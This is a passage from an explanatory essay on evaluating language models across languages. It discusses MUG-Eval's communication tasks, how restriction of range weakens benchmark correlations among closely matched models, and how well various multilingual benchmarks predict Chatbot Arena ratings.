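A study from the year before found strong correlations between multiple-choice accuracy and a measure of generation. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MUG-Eval*, had two copies of the same model communicate in the language under test. Each copy has information that the other lacks, so they can succeed only if the text that one writes is clear enough for the other. There are three tasks:

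- In a guessing game, one copy knows a secret word. The other has a list of 100 words and may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions.
- In a reading task, one copy has a passage from Belebele. The other has the question and its four options, and may ask up to ten yes-or-no questions before choosing.
- In a programming task, one copy describes a short Python function in words, and the other rebuilds the function from the description.

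A program checks the guessed word, the chosen option or the behaviour of the rebuilt function, and another program checks the language of the questions and descriptions. The method therefore needs no reference texts for the writing and no model judge. The yes-or-no replies are in English, so the score depends mainly on the model's questions and descriptions.

Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages. GPT-4o won the guessing game 72.6% of the time in high-resource languages and 44.8% in low-resource ones, while Llama 3.1 8B won 12.6% and 5.0% of the time. Scores on the three tasks correlated with scores on Belebele, Global-MMLU and MultiQ, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.90. In MultiQ, models answer simple questions in their own words, and a model judges whether the answers are right.

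Song and colleagues pooled all models and languages to compute these correlations, which gives up to 240 data points. Each point is one model in one language, such as Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba or GPT-4o in English. The correlations therefore show that strong models in well-resourced languages tend to do well on everything and that small models in low-resource languages tend to do badly, but not that Belebele can identify the better of two strong models in Swahili. Testing that would require computing the correlation separately for each language, preferably among models of similar strength.

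The reading task also compares the same items in two formats across 30 languages. The best scores were about 95% on ordinary Belebele and about 80% when the model had to ask for the information. Scores in the two formats correlated at 0.89, but both formats end with the model picking an option, and the shared questions make agreement more likely. Some of the drop comes from ambiguous questions that the copy of the model that has the passage can't answer properly, so the drop doesn't measure writing ability alone.

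Success in the guessing game depends on strategy as well as language. Even in English, Gemini 2.0 Flash won only 51.4% of the games. The researchers examined 160 of GPT-4o's conversations in English and Korean and found that most failures in the guessing game came from poorly chosen questions.

Success also does not show that the text is well written. Song and colleagues point out that a model that writes the bare minimum scores the same as one that writes elegantly if both complete the task. The faulty sentence about Siti would pass here too, because the second copy would understand it. Song and colleagues did not do a full human evaluation, so the correlation between their scores and native speakers' ratings is unknown.

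### Close rivals and very different models

The results from round-trip translation and *MUG-Eval* are compatible, because a correlation depends on which models one compares. Take six invented models with these scores out of 100:

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 42 |
| C | 65 | 58 |
| D | 86 | 84 |
| E | 88 | 80 |
| F | 90 | 78 |

Across all six models, the ordinary correlation between accuracy and writing quality is 0.99. Among D, E and F, however, the order by accuracy is the reverse of the order by writing quality. A developer could reliably use accuracy to see that D writes better than A, but choosing the most accurate of the top three would mean choosing the worst writer among them.

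Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a general ability that both tests share and a part that is specific to that test. If s is the standard deviation of the general ability across the models, and e is that of each specific part, the expected correlation between the tests is:

correlation = s² / (s² + e²)

If general ability has a standard deviation of s = 20 points across models and the specific parts have one of e = 5, the correlation is 400/425 = 0.94. Among models of similar ability, s might be only 2 points. If e is still 5, the correlation falls to 4/29 = 0.14, although neither test has changed. With a true correlation of 0.14 and only six models, an observed correlation of −0.26 would not be surprising.

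The published averages from Song and colleagues show the same effect. In high-resource languages, the eight models' scores in the guessing game and the programming task have a rank correlation of 0.81. Among the four models that did best in the guessing game, the correlation is exactly 0. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the example shows that a high correlation across all the models can disappear when only the best ones are compared.

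Reasoning is a plausible source of the specific part. A gain of 7 points on a knowledge test, or of 20 in mathematics, is small compared with the gap between a model that guesses and one that scores 90%, but large compared with the few points that usually separate leading models.

### Thirty models and eight tests

Wu and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests differ greatly in how well they predict user ratings within the same group of models, so range is not all that matters. They ranked 30 models on eight tests in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, and compared each ranking with the ratings on Chatbot Arena at the end of 2024. The table shows the lowest and highest rank correlation across the languages for seven of the tests.

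| Test | Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Solve school mathematics problems | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| ARC | Pick answers to school science questions | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| XNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Global-MMLU | Pick answers to exam questions | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | Pick answers to exam questions | 0.30 | 0.47 |
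| XQuAD | Answer questions about a passage | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The answer format doesn't explain these differences. ARC, which is multiple-choice, predicts the ratings about as well as MGSM, where models write out their solutions. Models also write their own answers for XQuAD, but it predicts the ratings worst. This may be because its usual scoring penalises full sentences, which users may well prefer to a bare name or date.

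Wu and colleagues suggest that science and mathematics tests would have an advantage because reasoning depends little on the language and suffers less from poor translation. This can't fully explain the results, because their eighth test, a machine-translated version of HellaSwag in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, reached rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.81 in French, German, Spanish and Russian. The two versions of MMLU did much worse, although they also contain many science questions. With 30 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, and neither version reaches that in Spanish or Russian.

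Scores on translated mathematics tests had a rank correlation of at least 0.71 with user ratings among these 30 models, but −0.09 among the six close rivals that Skorobogat and colleagues compared. The six models' narrower range of ability may not be the only cause of this difference, because they are also newer and the tests differ in difficulty.

Questions from local exams may predict ratings better than translated ones. In Chinese, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 for CMMLU, which draws on Chinese exams, against 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for Global-MMLU. The difference is plausible, since Chinese users presumably care more about Chinese topics than about American law. But the evidence comes from one local test in one language, and with 30 models the rough 95% interval around 0.68 runs from 0.4 to 0.8. INCLUDE also consists of local exam questions, but it was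 not a useful guide among the six close rivals.

Better translation made less difference than local content. Global-MMLU, which relies more on human translators, had a higher correlation than machine-translated MMLU in all five languages, but by at most 0.03. Because the ratings date from 2024, these figures may also overstate how useful MMLU is for judging today's leading models, whose scores are much closer together near the top of the scale.
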